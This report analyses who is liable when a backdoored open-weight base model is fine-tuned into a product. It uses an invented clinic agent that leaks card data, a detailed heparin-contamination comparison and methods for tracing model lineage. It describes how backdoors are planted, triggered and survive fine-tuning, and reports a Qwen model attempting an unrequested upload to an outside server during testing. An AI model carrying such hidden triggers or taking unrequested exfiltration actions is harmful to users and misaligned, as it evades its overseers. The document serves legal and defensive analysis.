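# Assigning responsibility when a backdoored base model is fine-tuned downstream

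## How a hidden behaviour passes from a base model into products

A backdoored base model is a general-purpose AI model, released for others to build on, that contains a deliberately hidden behaviour. The behaviour appears only under a condition chosen by whoever planted it. A company that adapts the model for its own product can unknowingly carry the behaviour over, and this may harm the people who use the product. It is hard to decide who should have prevented the harm and who should pay for it, because the product has several makers and some of them have never dealt with each other.

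Drug supply chains pose a similar problem. A drug's active ingredient, the substance that produces its effect, often comes from a different company than the one that sells the drug, and a contaminated ingredient can pass through several firms before it reaches a patient. Regulators and courts have had to decide who is responsible in such cases, but no court is known to have done so for a backdoored model. Much of what anyone can say about the AI case is therefore inference from general law and from precedents like the drug cases.

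### From trained weights to a finished product

A language model is a set of files holding billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains and releases the model, sets those numbers by running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting them a little at a time. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change. Halting downloads can slow the spread of a released model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but the developer cannot take back existing copies, and their holders can modify and share them without oversight.

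Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. It starts from the downloaded model's parameters and adjusts them. The fine-tuner (the company that does this and sells or runs the resulting product) saves money because it does not have to teach a model language from scratch. But it also inherits whatever else the parameters encode, which can include a backdoor, because some backdoors survive fine-tuning.

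A backdoor's trigger is the word, phrase or circumstance that activates it. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so it can pass ordinary tests. Engineers cannot find the backdoor by looking for a suspicious line of code, because the behaviour is stored in the same numerical parameters as everything else the model can do.

A model only produces output, so it can do damage only if it has access to something else, and that access usually comes from further down the chain. An agent is a software system that uses a model to pursue a goal by calling tools and taking actions. Whoever builds the agent decides which records it can read, where it can send data and which steps need a person's approval. *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, bases a theory of responsibility on this kind of control. It argues that several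 parties may answer for one incident because each controlled a different opportunity to stop it.

### An invented example: 200 clinics

Suppose a company downloads a free open-weight model from a public site. It fine-tunes the model on conversations about appointments and bills, connects it to a payment system, and sells the result as a customer-service agent to 200 clinics. Months later, a trigger appears in messages to the agent, and the agent starts sending patients' payment details to an outside address. Losses total $10 million, an average of $50,000 per clinic.

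*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides AI supply chains into infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing companies and users. Assigning blame for a backdoor requires a finer division of the middle of the chain, because a model file can change hands, and is sometimes altered, between the developer and the fine-tuner.

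| Actor | What it does | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Provides text for training | Websites and data vendors behind the base model |
| Developer | Trains and releases the base model | The organisation that published the free model |
| Repackager | Compresses, converts or re-uploads another's model | Whoever made the copy, if the fine-tuner did not take the original |
| Hosting site | Offers models for public download | A site such as Hugging Face |
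| Fine-tuner | Adapts the model and sells or runs the product | The company that sold the agent |
| Business customer | Buys the product and uses it on the public | The 200 clinics |
| Person harmed | Bears the loss | The patients |

One company can fill several of these roles. The patients probably know only the clinic, and the clinic may know only the fine-tuner.

### Four ways in

The patients see the same theft however the behaviour got into the agent, but the entry point greatly affects how responsibility is divided among everyone above them in the supply chain.

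If the developer planted the backdoor itself, it knew of the danger, released the model anyway, and presumably hid the behaviour from anyone who might test for it. This is the simplest case morally but can be the hardest to act on, because the developer may be abroad or impossible to identify.

An outsider may instead have corrupted the developer's training data, which security researchers call data poisoning. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, by the UK law firm Penningtons, cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which as few as 250 malicious samples were enough to create a backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was harmless gibberish, but the small number matters for responsibility because an attacker does not need a large share of the training data, and the developer must look for a few hundred bad samples in an enormous collection. In this case,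 the developer is a victim of the attack but also passed the harm on to everyone else.

A repackager may have added the backdoor after the developer released a clean model. The developer's published test results could then be accurate but describe a different file from the one the fine-tuner downloaded. Altered copies are common. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Nothing suggests that these copies contain backdoors, but they all differ from their originals by design, so a user could not determine whether one had a backdoor just by finding that the two files differ.

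The last possibility is that the behaviour lies dormant until fine-tuning makes it available. Before then, the base model behaves properly in every test, with or without the trigger. An honest developer, a careful hosting site and a fine-tuner who tested the download before adapting it could all have found nothing.

Fine-tuning can also cause unsafe behaviour in a model with no backdoor, which is easy to confuse with the dormant case. Penningtons describes an experiment by Betley, Tan, Warncke and others, who trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and got unsafe answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Nobody had hidden anything in the model beforehand. If the clinic agent went wrong in that way, the fine-tuner's data would be the natural place to look for the cause. With a dormant backdoor, the fine-tuner's training is a necessary step in the harm, but someone else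 supplied the dangerous behaviour.

### Duties before the harm, liability after it

Two kinds of rule apply to a chain like this. Duties owed before harm require companies to take precautions such as testing the model, keeping records and warning buyers. These duties may come from a statute, a contract or a general obligation to take care, and a regulator can often enforce a statutory duty before anyone is hurt. Under the EU's AI Act, as Penningtons notes, the most serious breaches can bring fines of €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover. Liability after harm determines who must compensate the injured. Hopkins and colleagues draw a similar line between prevention, which reduces a harm before it occurs, and reparation, which compensates for it afterwards.

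A fine-tuner that skips a legally required test has breached a duty, but it owes no compensation if no patient is harmed. It might also have to compensate patients even if it did everything the law required, depending on which form of liability applies.

Patients who sue the fine-tuner in negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care, have to show that a reasonably careful company would have acted differently and that doing so would have prevented the theft. If the fine-tuner ran every sensible check and none of them found the backdoor, the claim fails. Under strict liability, the patients would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, and the fine-tuner's diligence would be no defence. A product that sends card details to a thief looks defective in the ordinary sense of the word. It is less certain whether a court would treat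 software as a product for this purpose. Strict liability also developed around bodily injury and property damage, so it fits stolen payment details less well.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when nobody was careless. If an outsider poisoned the training data so skilfully that neither the developer nor the fine-tuner could reasonably have noticed, the patients bear the $10 million loss under negligence unless someone catches the attacker, whereas strict liability makes a company pay. If the developer planted the backdoor on purpose, it has committed an intentional wrong, and the patients need neither doctrine to establish its fault, though they still have to identify it and collect the money.

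The Drupal founder's essay says he once favoured something like a drug regulator for software, but now objects to the comparison with medicine because a regulator approves a drug for particular uses, while people put a general-purpose model to many. He now prefers the comparison with cars, where separate rules bind manufacturers and drivers. His objection is a good argument against licensing models before release. It is weaker against the comparison with contaminated ingredients, because that comparison concerns a hidden defect passing through several companies, and a stolen card number is a loss whatever use the model's developer had in mind.

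### How common these chains are

Real companies have built products much like the clinic agent. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on their joint investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, and nothing in their three company studies shows that a backdoor harmed anyone. But the studies give unusually detailed evidence of how supply chains are built, because the companies supplied documents and briefings.

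Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

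Airbnb and DoorDash also said that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. This may be the most important detail in the investigation for liability, because a company that downloads a free model may have only the licence that came with it. By comparison, a drug company that buys an ingredient has a supplier, an invoice and usually some written promise about quality.

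Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, according to the site's spring 2026 report, quoted in AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) repeats an estimate that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base. Both numbers describe where models come from, not the share of commercial products built on somebody else's weights. A downloaded model may end up in a product, be used only for a brief experiment, or never be used.

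The widest survey of the companies involved, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), also dates from November 2026. Starting from 36 large model providers, Cen and colleagues used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, dating from November 2022 onwards. The resulting network had about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after they removed those that appeared only rarely. They warn that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce a system. Their map links organisations rather than individual models, so it cannot show how many products descend from one base model. Because it relies on announcements and news coverage, it also probably underrepresents chains like the clinic's, where a model is downloaded for free and there is no deal to announce.

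### Laboratory demonstrations and real incidents

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a backdoored base model harming the customers of a company that built on it. Researchers have repeatedly shown in the laboratory that such backdoors are possible, but these demonstrations provide little evidence of how often anyone plants one.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) showed that a very small edit to a capable model could turn it into a "sleeper agent", and that advanced AI agents could detect such edits. Microsoft had not seen the technique used outside the laboratory, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (Kobie, 2026). That statement covers only one technique, and the victims of an effective backdoor might not know they had one.

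The closest thing to a field incident involves a Qwen model. On October 26, 2026, the Canadian company Cohere, which sells competing models, published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. During a security evaluation, Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead issued a command to upload a short test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's test environment blocked the connection. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, and repeating the prompt produced a normal detection rule. AsiaOne reports Cohere's estimate that up to 100 such attempts a week could occur on a service whose agents take 10 million actions in that time.

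Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was a deliberate backdoor or left over from training, and outside researchers thought a training quirk more likely. The security company Check Point then replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). The model filled in 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). This spread weakens the case for a planted instruction, because an attacker would presumably want the data sent to one address. But the replays began after the model had already started its tool call, so they cannot show how often it would start one unprompted. Wes seems right that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor".

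Luria, writing for Hirundo, a company that sells modifications to AI models, reports that in the company's tests Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application when the request named a US defence contractor than when it named a Chinese one. This resembles a triggered backdoor because the behaviour depends on a phrase in the request, but it would only be a backdoor if somebody had hidden it on purpose. The difference could also come from patterns in the training data that nobody intended.

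Criminals use hosting sites to spread malicious software. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* reports that the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository that impersonated an OpenAI release and fetched further code from attackers' servers during setup. Six other repositories contained almost identical code. The attackers had put the code in files that accompany the weights, where a programmer can read it and security software might catch it. Running the code could have compromised a fine-tuner's computers, but the weights the fine-tuner went on to train would not have contained the attack.

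## The heparin contamination of 2007–2008 and who was held responsible

Heparin is a drug that prevents blood clots, often given during heart surgery and kidney dialysis. In late 2007, American patients began to react badly to it, often within minutes of a dose, with falling blood pressure, nausea and shortness of breath. Investigators traced the reactions to a cheap synthetic substitute that somebody had apparently mixed into the raw material in China. The mixture then passed through two American companies, which tested it and found nothing wrong.

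The heparin case is probably the closest drug contamination case to a backdoored base model, because the contaminant was in the ingredient itself and looked like real heparin. Official inquiries and years of lawsuits also produced an unusually detailed account of what each company did.

### From pig intestines to patients

Manufacturers make heparin from the lining of pig intestines. David Strunce, chief executive of Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), described the supply chain to Congress in *Statement of David G. Strunce* (2008). SPL was the Wisconsin company that made the active ingredient. Chinese slaughterhouses supplied intestines to small workshops, which extracted crude heparin. Consolidators combined small quantities from different workshops into larger lots and sold them to SPL. In the chain that led to the American recall, 10 to 12 workshops supplied two consolidators.

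SPL purified the crude heparin in Wisconsin and, from 2004, also at Changzhou SPL, a Chinese plant in which it held a majority stake. It sold the purified ingredient to Baxter, a large American healthcare company, which made it into vials of injectable heparin in New Jersey. Baxter sold the vials to wholesalers, which supplied hospitals and clinics. Baxter supplied about half the heparin sold in the United States, according to *In re Heparin Prods. Liab. Litig.* (2011), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio in the combined federal lawsuits.

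A children's hospital in St. Louis noticed reactions among its dialysis patients in November 2007. On January 9, 2008, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that Baxter's heparin might be the cause. Baxter recalled nine lots that month and almost all its heparin at the end of February. The FDA identified the contaminant on March 17.

By then the substitute had been circulating for almost two years. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that companies checked their stored samples in 2008 and found contaminated crude heparin from as early as May 2006. At least ten countries found the same substance in their supplies, although only the United States and Germany saw a rise in reactions.

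### Why the substitute passed the tests

The contaminant was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS). Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a cheap natural product that people take as a supplement for arthritis. Adding sulfate groups to it produces OSCS, which does not occur in nature and slows clotting much as heparin does. An FDA official told congressional investigators that OSCS cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin (Nelson, 2008, *Staff Testimony*).

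The financial incentive to adulterate heparin was growing at the time. Pew, an American research and policy organisation, notes that disease had greatly reduced China's pig herds and that the cost of heparin more than doubled between May and November 2007. It cites one industry insider's estimate that the fraud used one to three tons of OSCS and earned the sellers $1 million to $3 million.

American drugs must meet the standards of the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which also specifies the tests that manufacturers use. For heparin, these included a potency test, which measured how strongly a sample slowed clotting. OSCS also slows clotting, so a batch diluted with it could still look potent enough.

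Purification did not remove the OSCS either. Baxter's chief executive, Robert Parkinson, explained why in his testimony to Congress, published by the Daily Herald as *Parkinson*. Heparin molecules carry an exceptionally strong electric charge, which keeps them dissolved in water. When a manufacturer adds alcohol, the most strongly charged material drops out first, and in a normal batch that is heparin. OSCS has even more sulfate groups than heparin, so it drops out earlier still. The step designed to separate heparin from its impurities therefore collected OSCS too.

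Baxter tested every lot, although the rules allowed it to test only a sample, but its tests could not distinguish heparin from the contaminant. The methods that eventually worked were nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals a molecule's structure by its response to a magnetic field, and capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how they move through an electric field. Both showed a signal in the recalled heparin that was missing from unaffected lots. The FDA published its screening methods on March 6, 2008, two months after it first heard of the reactions. Neither method was new, but no regulator had required them for heparin, and Strunce said that nobody in the industry was using them for this purpose.

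The evidence that the contamination was deliberate is circumstantial but strong. OSCS is synthetic, it imitates the property that buyers measured, and it cost about a hundredth as much as the material it replaced. The FDA believes the motive was money. Chinese officials denied that the contamination happened in China.

### How many people died

The most widely repeated figure is 81 deaths. According to Medical Device Daily, this was the FDA's count of people in the United States who had received heparin and died after allergic reactions since January 2007. The count does not establish that heparin caused each death. *Congressmen Slam FDA's Handling of Investigation Into Tainted Chinese Heparin* (Brennan, 2016) reports a larger figure of 149 deaths, which comes from a 2016 letter by members of Congress.

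The FDA could say much less about individual cases. It analysed 94 death reports it received in the first three months of 2008 and judged three of the deaths to be "probable or likely" results of heparin. Even for those three, it did not know whether the heparin contained OSCS, because the reports did not give the lot numbers. GAO read all 94 reports and found lot numbers in only 13. Many of the patients had been gravely ill, and their illness could have caused the same symptoms.

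The official counts could be too low as well as too high. Doctors and hospitals did not have to report bad reactions to drugs, so the FDA may never have received reports of some deaths.

The evidence that the contaminated heparin made people ill is much stronger. CDC researchers compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not, and found that Baxter heparin was the factor most strongly linked to reactions. They concluded that heparin containing OSCS had caused the outbreak, but the Ohio court notes that they made no such finding about the reported deaths. The FDA received reports of 176 adverse events that occurred in February 2008, compared with 13 in February 2007 and seven in February 2009.

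### The missed inspection and the late audit

In February 2004 Baxter asked the FDA to approve Changzhou SPL as a heparin supplier. The FDA would normally have considered inspecting the plant, but an employee selected "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a computer menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical". The software accepted the wrong name even though the employee had entered the correct identifying numbers for Baxter's application and the plant's technical file. Nelson reports that FDA inspectors had visited Changzhou Pharmaceutical's plant in 2002 to check its production of a diuretic and an antibiotic, both simple drugs. The official in charge considered that visit recent enough, and in June 2004 the FDA approved Changzhou SPL's plant without inspecting it.

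Baxter knew that the FDA had never inspected the plant, and relied on a December 2002 audit by Wyeth, the previous owner of the heparin business. Baxter's own auditors first visited in September 2007, more than three years after the approval. In February 2008, the company closed out the problems they had found. That same month, FDA inspectors found the plant unfit to supply the American market. Nelson concluded that either Baxter's auditors were "less than competent" or the plant had deteriorated radically in five months.

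Parkinson accepted that Baxter should have done its own audit before it started buying. He also told Congress that the company did not rely on FDA inspections to ensure quality, because "that's our job, independent of the FDA's role". But he doubted that another audit would have found the contaminant.

FDA inspectors reported that Changzhou SPL could not show that its process removed impurities and lacked an adequate system for evaluating its suppliers or their crude heparin. The FDA warned the plant in April 2008 that these failings made its heparin adulterated, a legal term that covers drugs made without the required controls as well as drugs that contain a contaminant. The plant also had little oversight in China because the authorities there had listed it as a chemical plant.

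Strunce rejected the FDA's assessment. He said SPL had audited its consolidators for more than a decade, had started approving individual workshops in 2006, and had passed audits by outside companies. He also argued that nothing on the FDA's list had caused the contamination, because no test then used for heparin could have detected OSCS.

His argument has some force. Nelson, who was highly critical of both the companies and the FDA, conceded that an inspection in 2004 could not have detected a substitute that reached the plant's supply in 2007. An inspector might still have found the weak checks on suppliers, and better checks might have discouraged the fraud or made it easier to trace, but nobody can show that they would have prevented it. The case is a real example of how a party can breach a duty without necessarily owing compensation.

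SPL's conduct after the recalls is harder to excuse. A corporate customer complained to the company about contamination in October 2008, when the whole industry knew about OSCS. SPL did not start investigating the cause until September 2009, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA probes SPL over contaminated heparin*.

### The search for the culprits

Efforts to trace the contamination stopped at the consolidators and workshops. Pew reports that they refused to admit the investigators Baxter sent in 2008 to examine its supply chain. Two consolidators also restricted FDA inspectors, and one would not let them walk through its laboratory or read its records. The FDA still closed both inspections as needing no action. Its officials told GAO that they lacked the evidence to block the firms' imports and that refusing a full inspection was generally not enough by itself.

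The FDA asked to conduct a criminal investigation in China, and the Chinese government refused. China's drug regulator had also sealed some companies' heparin stocks, which prevented at least one manufacturer from identifying which suppliers had sold it contaminated material. That manufacturer finished its tests about a year later and permanently dropped two suppliers.

Some members of Congress thought the FDA could have done more with the information it had. In 2010, two of them accused it of neglecting credible leads about a Chinese company, Chongqing Imperial, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Baxter pays $625K in first heparin contamination suit*. The 2016 letter blamed poor communication between two FDA offices for a four-year delay in import alerts against more than 20 Chinese firms. These accusations come from the agency's critics, but they concern a real weakness. The FDA had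 limited powers abroad and did not always use the powers it had at the border.

Nobody has publicly identified the people who added the OSCS. Patients who wanted compensation had to seek it from the companies that had unknowingly sold the contaminated heparin.

### The Illinois verdict

Patients and their families filed hundreds of lawsuits. The first to reach a verdict concerned Steven Johansen, a 63-year-old from the Chicago area who received heparin during dialysis and then a larger dose in hospital in December 2007. In June 2011 an Illinois jury awarded his estate $625,000, as the Daily Herald's *Deerfield's Baxter Int. loses contaminated heparin case* reported.

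The fullest account comes from the estate's own lawyers, in Nolan Law Group's *Jury Finds Against Baxter Healthcare Corporation In Nation's First Contaminated Chinese Heparin* (2011). They say the jury found against both Baxter and SPL, and did not have to decide whether the heparin was defective because the judge had already ruled it "defective as a matter of law". Their description fits strict liability. The verdict is therefore some evidence that a company can have to pay even if it is a supplier higher up the chain, or if the contaminant could pass the standard tests.

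The verdict is limited evidence, however, because it came from a jury in one county and does not bind other courts. The award was for five days of pain and suffering, so it does not show that the jury thought heparin had killed Johansen.

### Allen v. American Capital

The last of the combined federal cases, *Allen v. American Capital*, produced a more detailed ruling. Robert Allen, a 45-year-old radiologist, went into an Arizona hospital with abdominal pain in December 2007. He received several doses of heparin, had a heart attack and died in March 2008 after two heart replacements, one of them artificial. His wife and children sued Baxter, SPL and SPL's majority owner, the investment company American Capital. In 2017 a federal court in Arizona decided which parts of the case a jury could hear.

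The family wanted punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the person harmed. Arizona law reserves them for a defendant whose "evil hand was guided by an evil mind". The family had to show that the defendant meant to injure someone, acted out of spite, or knew of a substantial risk of serious injury and consciously disregarded it. They also had to meet a higher standard of proof than for ordinary compensation.

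The judge refused to let the jury consider punitive damages. Baxter and SPL had presented evidence that an unknown outsider designed the adulteration to pass the USP tests, that both companies used those tests, and that neither knew of the contamination until after Allen's treatment. The family's argument that Baxter's senior managers had been deeply confused about how SPL operated hurt their case, because the judge reasoned that Baxter could not have consciously disregarded a risk it did not understand.

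The family had more evidence about SPL, including several suggestions from its staff for better tests. One employee had written that it was "essential" to analyse heparin by nuclear magnetic resonance and another method, beyond what the USP and customers required. An SPL executive had recommended a test for a related substance, and the judge accepted that this test would have detected OSCS. The family also pointed to a 1989 article on how to tell heparin from OSCS. But the judge thought these documents showed people trying to understand their process or satisfy a customer. The employee wanted to give buyers fuller information about quality, and the executive did not think the test was urgent. Neither had said the testing they proposed was necessary to protect patients.

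SPL had also resold two lots to other manufacturers after one manufacturer rejected them for not meeting its specifications. Later tests found OSCS in both. The family said there was no sign that SPL had ever looked for the underlying cause. The judge answered that the lots had met some buyers' requirements and not others, and that nothing showed SPL thought them dangerous.

The family also alleged that SPL had openly discussed the risk of desperate workshops adulterating their product. That allegation failed for a similar reason. The documents showed that SPL was worried about suppliers mixing in sheep intestines, which it regarded as a commercial problem.

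The judge's reasoning depended on what the companies actually believed. Negligence does not depend on belief in this way, so a jury deciding a negligence claim might give the same documents much more weight. The judge drew this distinction when discussing the missed inspection: even if the companies had failed to pursue the FDA about it, that would show only negligence. Uncomfortably, Baxter's poor understanding of its supplier helped protect it from punishment, but the same ignorance could count against it in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

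The family's strict liability and negligence claims against Baxter and SPL survived. The ruling left a jury to decide whether Allen had received contaminated Baxter heparin and whether it had harmed him. The two sides had argued mainly over the expert evidence on those points.

American Capital also remained in the case, on narrower grounds. A shareholder is not normally liable for what a company does, and the judge found no basis for an exception, even though American Capital owned most of SPL and the two shared some directors. But an investor can be liable for its own conduct. A 2007 email indicated that American Capital had a decisive say in whether SPL's parent company would buy a supplier of pig material. The judge held that a jury could infer from this that American Capital had taken a direct part in making and selling heparin. A jury could also find that it knew of safety problems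 at SPL's facilities and helped the business continue anyway.

### What matches a backdoored model

The closest parallel is between OSCS and a backdoor that ordinary tests don't trigger. In both cases, a company can run the usual checks and honestly report that the product passed. More checks of the same kind add little, because whoever hid the hazard could find out in advance what the checks measure. The USP's tests were public, and so are many of the standard tests for language models.

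Purification also failed to remove the OSCS, because it resembled heparin. SPL had reason to expect purification to make crude heparin safer, just as a fine-tuner might hope that further training would overwrite a base model's flaws. Some backdoors also survive fine-tuning, though for different technical reasons.

A third similarity is that the culprit may be out of reach. In the invented clinic example, the person who poisoned the training data or uploaded an altered copy might be known only by a username. If courts treated that chain as they treated heparin, the patients would pursue the fine-tuner and any identifiable developer, and those companies would have to argue about their own responsibility in the culprit's absence. An investor that only owned shares in the developer would probably not be liable, but one that helped choose which training data to buy might be.

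The Arizona ruling also suggests how a court might treat a company that knew nothing of a backdoor and complied with accepted tests. The company would have a good defense against punitive damages but could still be liable for compensation. This is an inference from one trial judge's application of Arizona law to a drug. The same defense would not protect a developer that planted the backdoor itself.

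### Where the comparison breaks down

Heparin companies sold their product at every step. SPL had purchase orders with its suppliers, and Baxter had to name SPL's plant in an application to the FDA. Customers could also demand changes, and SPL adjusted its tests to meet their requirements. A company that downloads a model for free, as Airbnb and DoorDash did, may have no comparable leverage over the developer.

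The heparin industry also had an official standard for its product, the USP standard. It was inadequate, but regulators could revise it once they knew about OSCS, and from 2009 it required two tests that could detect the substance. Scientists could compare a suspect vial with pure heparin and look for the extra signal. No equivalent reference exists for a clean language model, because two harmless models can have completely different parameters.

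No official test for backdoors has the legal standing of the USP's tests for heparin. A fine-tuner therefore cannot cite such a test in its defense, and the people suing it cannot argue that it skipped one.

A backdoor may also be harder to detect than OSCS was. OSCS needed no trigger, so it could harm any susceptible patient who received enough of it, and the resulting cluster of reactions led investigators to Baxter. Whoever added it presumably hoped that nobody would react. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a rare trigger and a small number of victims, so the harm may never form a pattern that anyone notices.

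The most important legal difference may be what the buyer does to the ingredient. Baxter made the heparin it bought from SPL into a finished drug, a stage at which manufacturers also test, package and sterilise it. But Baxter did not set out to change the heparin molecule, and the OSCS in its vials was the same substance that investigators found in the crude material. Ordinary bottling could not have made a harmless ingredient dangerous. A fine-tuner changes the model's parameters, and in the dormant case its training activates a behaviour that the base model did not previously show. The base model's developer can therefore argue that the fine-tuner's work created the danger, an argument SPL could not make about Baxter.

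## Finding where the backdoor entered and proving it caused the harm

If the patients in the clinic example sued, the developer and the fine-tuner would each want to show that the backdoor came from somewhere else. The patients would need evidence that their clinic's copy of the model contained the backdoor, that the trigger appeared, and that the resulting behaviour caused their own loss. Each of these needs separate proof, because a patient could lose money to an ordinary phishing email while the clinic was running a backdoored agent.

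No known court decision sets out a procedure for tracing a backdoor. The heparin litigation and recent research on model ancestry suggest preserving the evidence, reproducing the behaviour, testing each ancestor of the model, checking how the files are related, and then looking for the earliest version with the fault.

### Preserving the files and logs

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Third Amended Pretrial Order Number 4* (2013) specified what the heparin companies had to keep and how much of it, which mattered because testing consumes heparin. Baxter had to preserve its raw test data and at least ten vials from every finished lot it held, however much testing it did. For lots that customers had returned, the minimum was 200 vials. SPL had to keep three grams of each lot of Chinese crude heparin and of the active ingredient made from it, and give the patients'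 lawyers 30 days' notice before using up or destroying any of this material.

Testing a model does not use it up, and both sides can work on identical copies, so the bigger danger is that someone overwrites or deletes the evidence. The fine-tuner might send all 200 clinics an update on the day it hears of the theft, and whoever uploaded the base model might delete it. An order modelled on the heparin one would cover the file the fine-tuner downloaded, every version it made from that file, the fine-tuning data, the agent's instructions and tool permissions, and the logs of messages and payments. It would also cover any record of which version each clinic was running on which day.

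### Reproducing the theft

Investigators would next run the preserved agent in a sealed environment with invented patients and card numbers. They would replay the logged messages, both as recorded and with the suspected trigger removed. If the agent sends out card numbers only when the trigger is present, that is good evidence of a backdoor.

A single clean run is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in a model, then fine-tuned it on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time when the trigger appeared. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one fine-tuned from a clean base (91.55% against 91.68%), so its ordinary performance did not reveal the backdoor. If the clinic agent's backdoor worked equally often and runs were independent, five replays would all look clean about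 8% of the time. Rarer behaviour takes far more attempts to reproduce. If it occurred once in 100,000 actions, the upper limit reported for the Qwen model that Cohere tested, investigators would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Testing each ancestor

Once the investigators can reproduce the theft, they can give the same messages to earlier versions of the model. Each version needs to run in the same test software, because a base model on its own has no access to a payment system.

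| Earliest version that misbehaves | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Developer's original release | The developer, its training data, or an older model it built on |
| Repackaged copy | The repackager |
| Fine-tuned model | The fine-tuning data, or a dormant backdoor in the base model |
| Only the complete agent | The instructions, software and tools around the model |

This comparison works only if the investigators have the right files. They can check exact copies with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, because changing even one parameter changes the hash. If the hash of the fine-tuner's download matches the one the developer published, no repackager altered the file. A digital signature adds evidence of who released it. Neither shows that the file is safe, since a developer can hash and sign a backdoored model.

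Hashes stop being useful once someone has compressed or fine-tuned the model, because harmless changes alter them too. Investigators then need a statistical test of whether one model descends from another.

### How lineage tests work

Public records are a poor guide to a model's ancestry. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and that more than 60% of its models have no documented parent. Uploaders can name the base model in an optional field, but the site does not verify what they enter.

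Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the ability to send a model questions. The tester gives the product and its suspected parent the same short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and records the next token (a word or part of a word) that each model produces. Their similarity is the share of prompts on which they agree:

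μ = number of prompts with the same next token ÷ total number of prompts

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester measures how often the product agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. The tester concludes that the product descends from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with any control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

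On two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches the test reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real ones (its recall). Two medical models can give similar answers because they cover the same subject, even if neither descends from the other. If the clinic agent's suspected parent were a medical model and all the controls were general-purpose ones, the test could therefore report a false match. Heavy fine-tuning can also hide a real relationship, and Nikolić and colleagues did not design the test to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it.

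Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares weights directly, checking a sample from a model against a database of 37 base models. It identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models in its main benchmark and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. These results are excellent, but the sample is small. Even if the 107 pairs had been chosen at random, zero errors would be compatible with a true false-match rate of nearly 3%. The tool cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, and deliberate disguise can defeat most of the signals it uses.

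It can also fail to distinguish two closely related parents. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of a fine-tuned model that matches two releases of Mistral-7B equally well. If only one release had a backdoor, a match to the family would not show whether the fine-tuned model came from that release. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) works on this problem by separating models with independent origins from those in the same series and those built on a shared base.

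Some models are merges, which combine the weights of several parents. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered each parent's share of one merge to within about one percentage point of the published recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%. These shares would be a bad basis for dividing blame, because a parent that supplied 30% of the weights could have supplied the whole backdoor.

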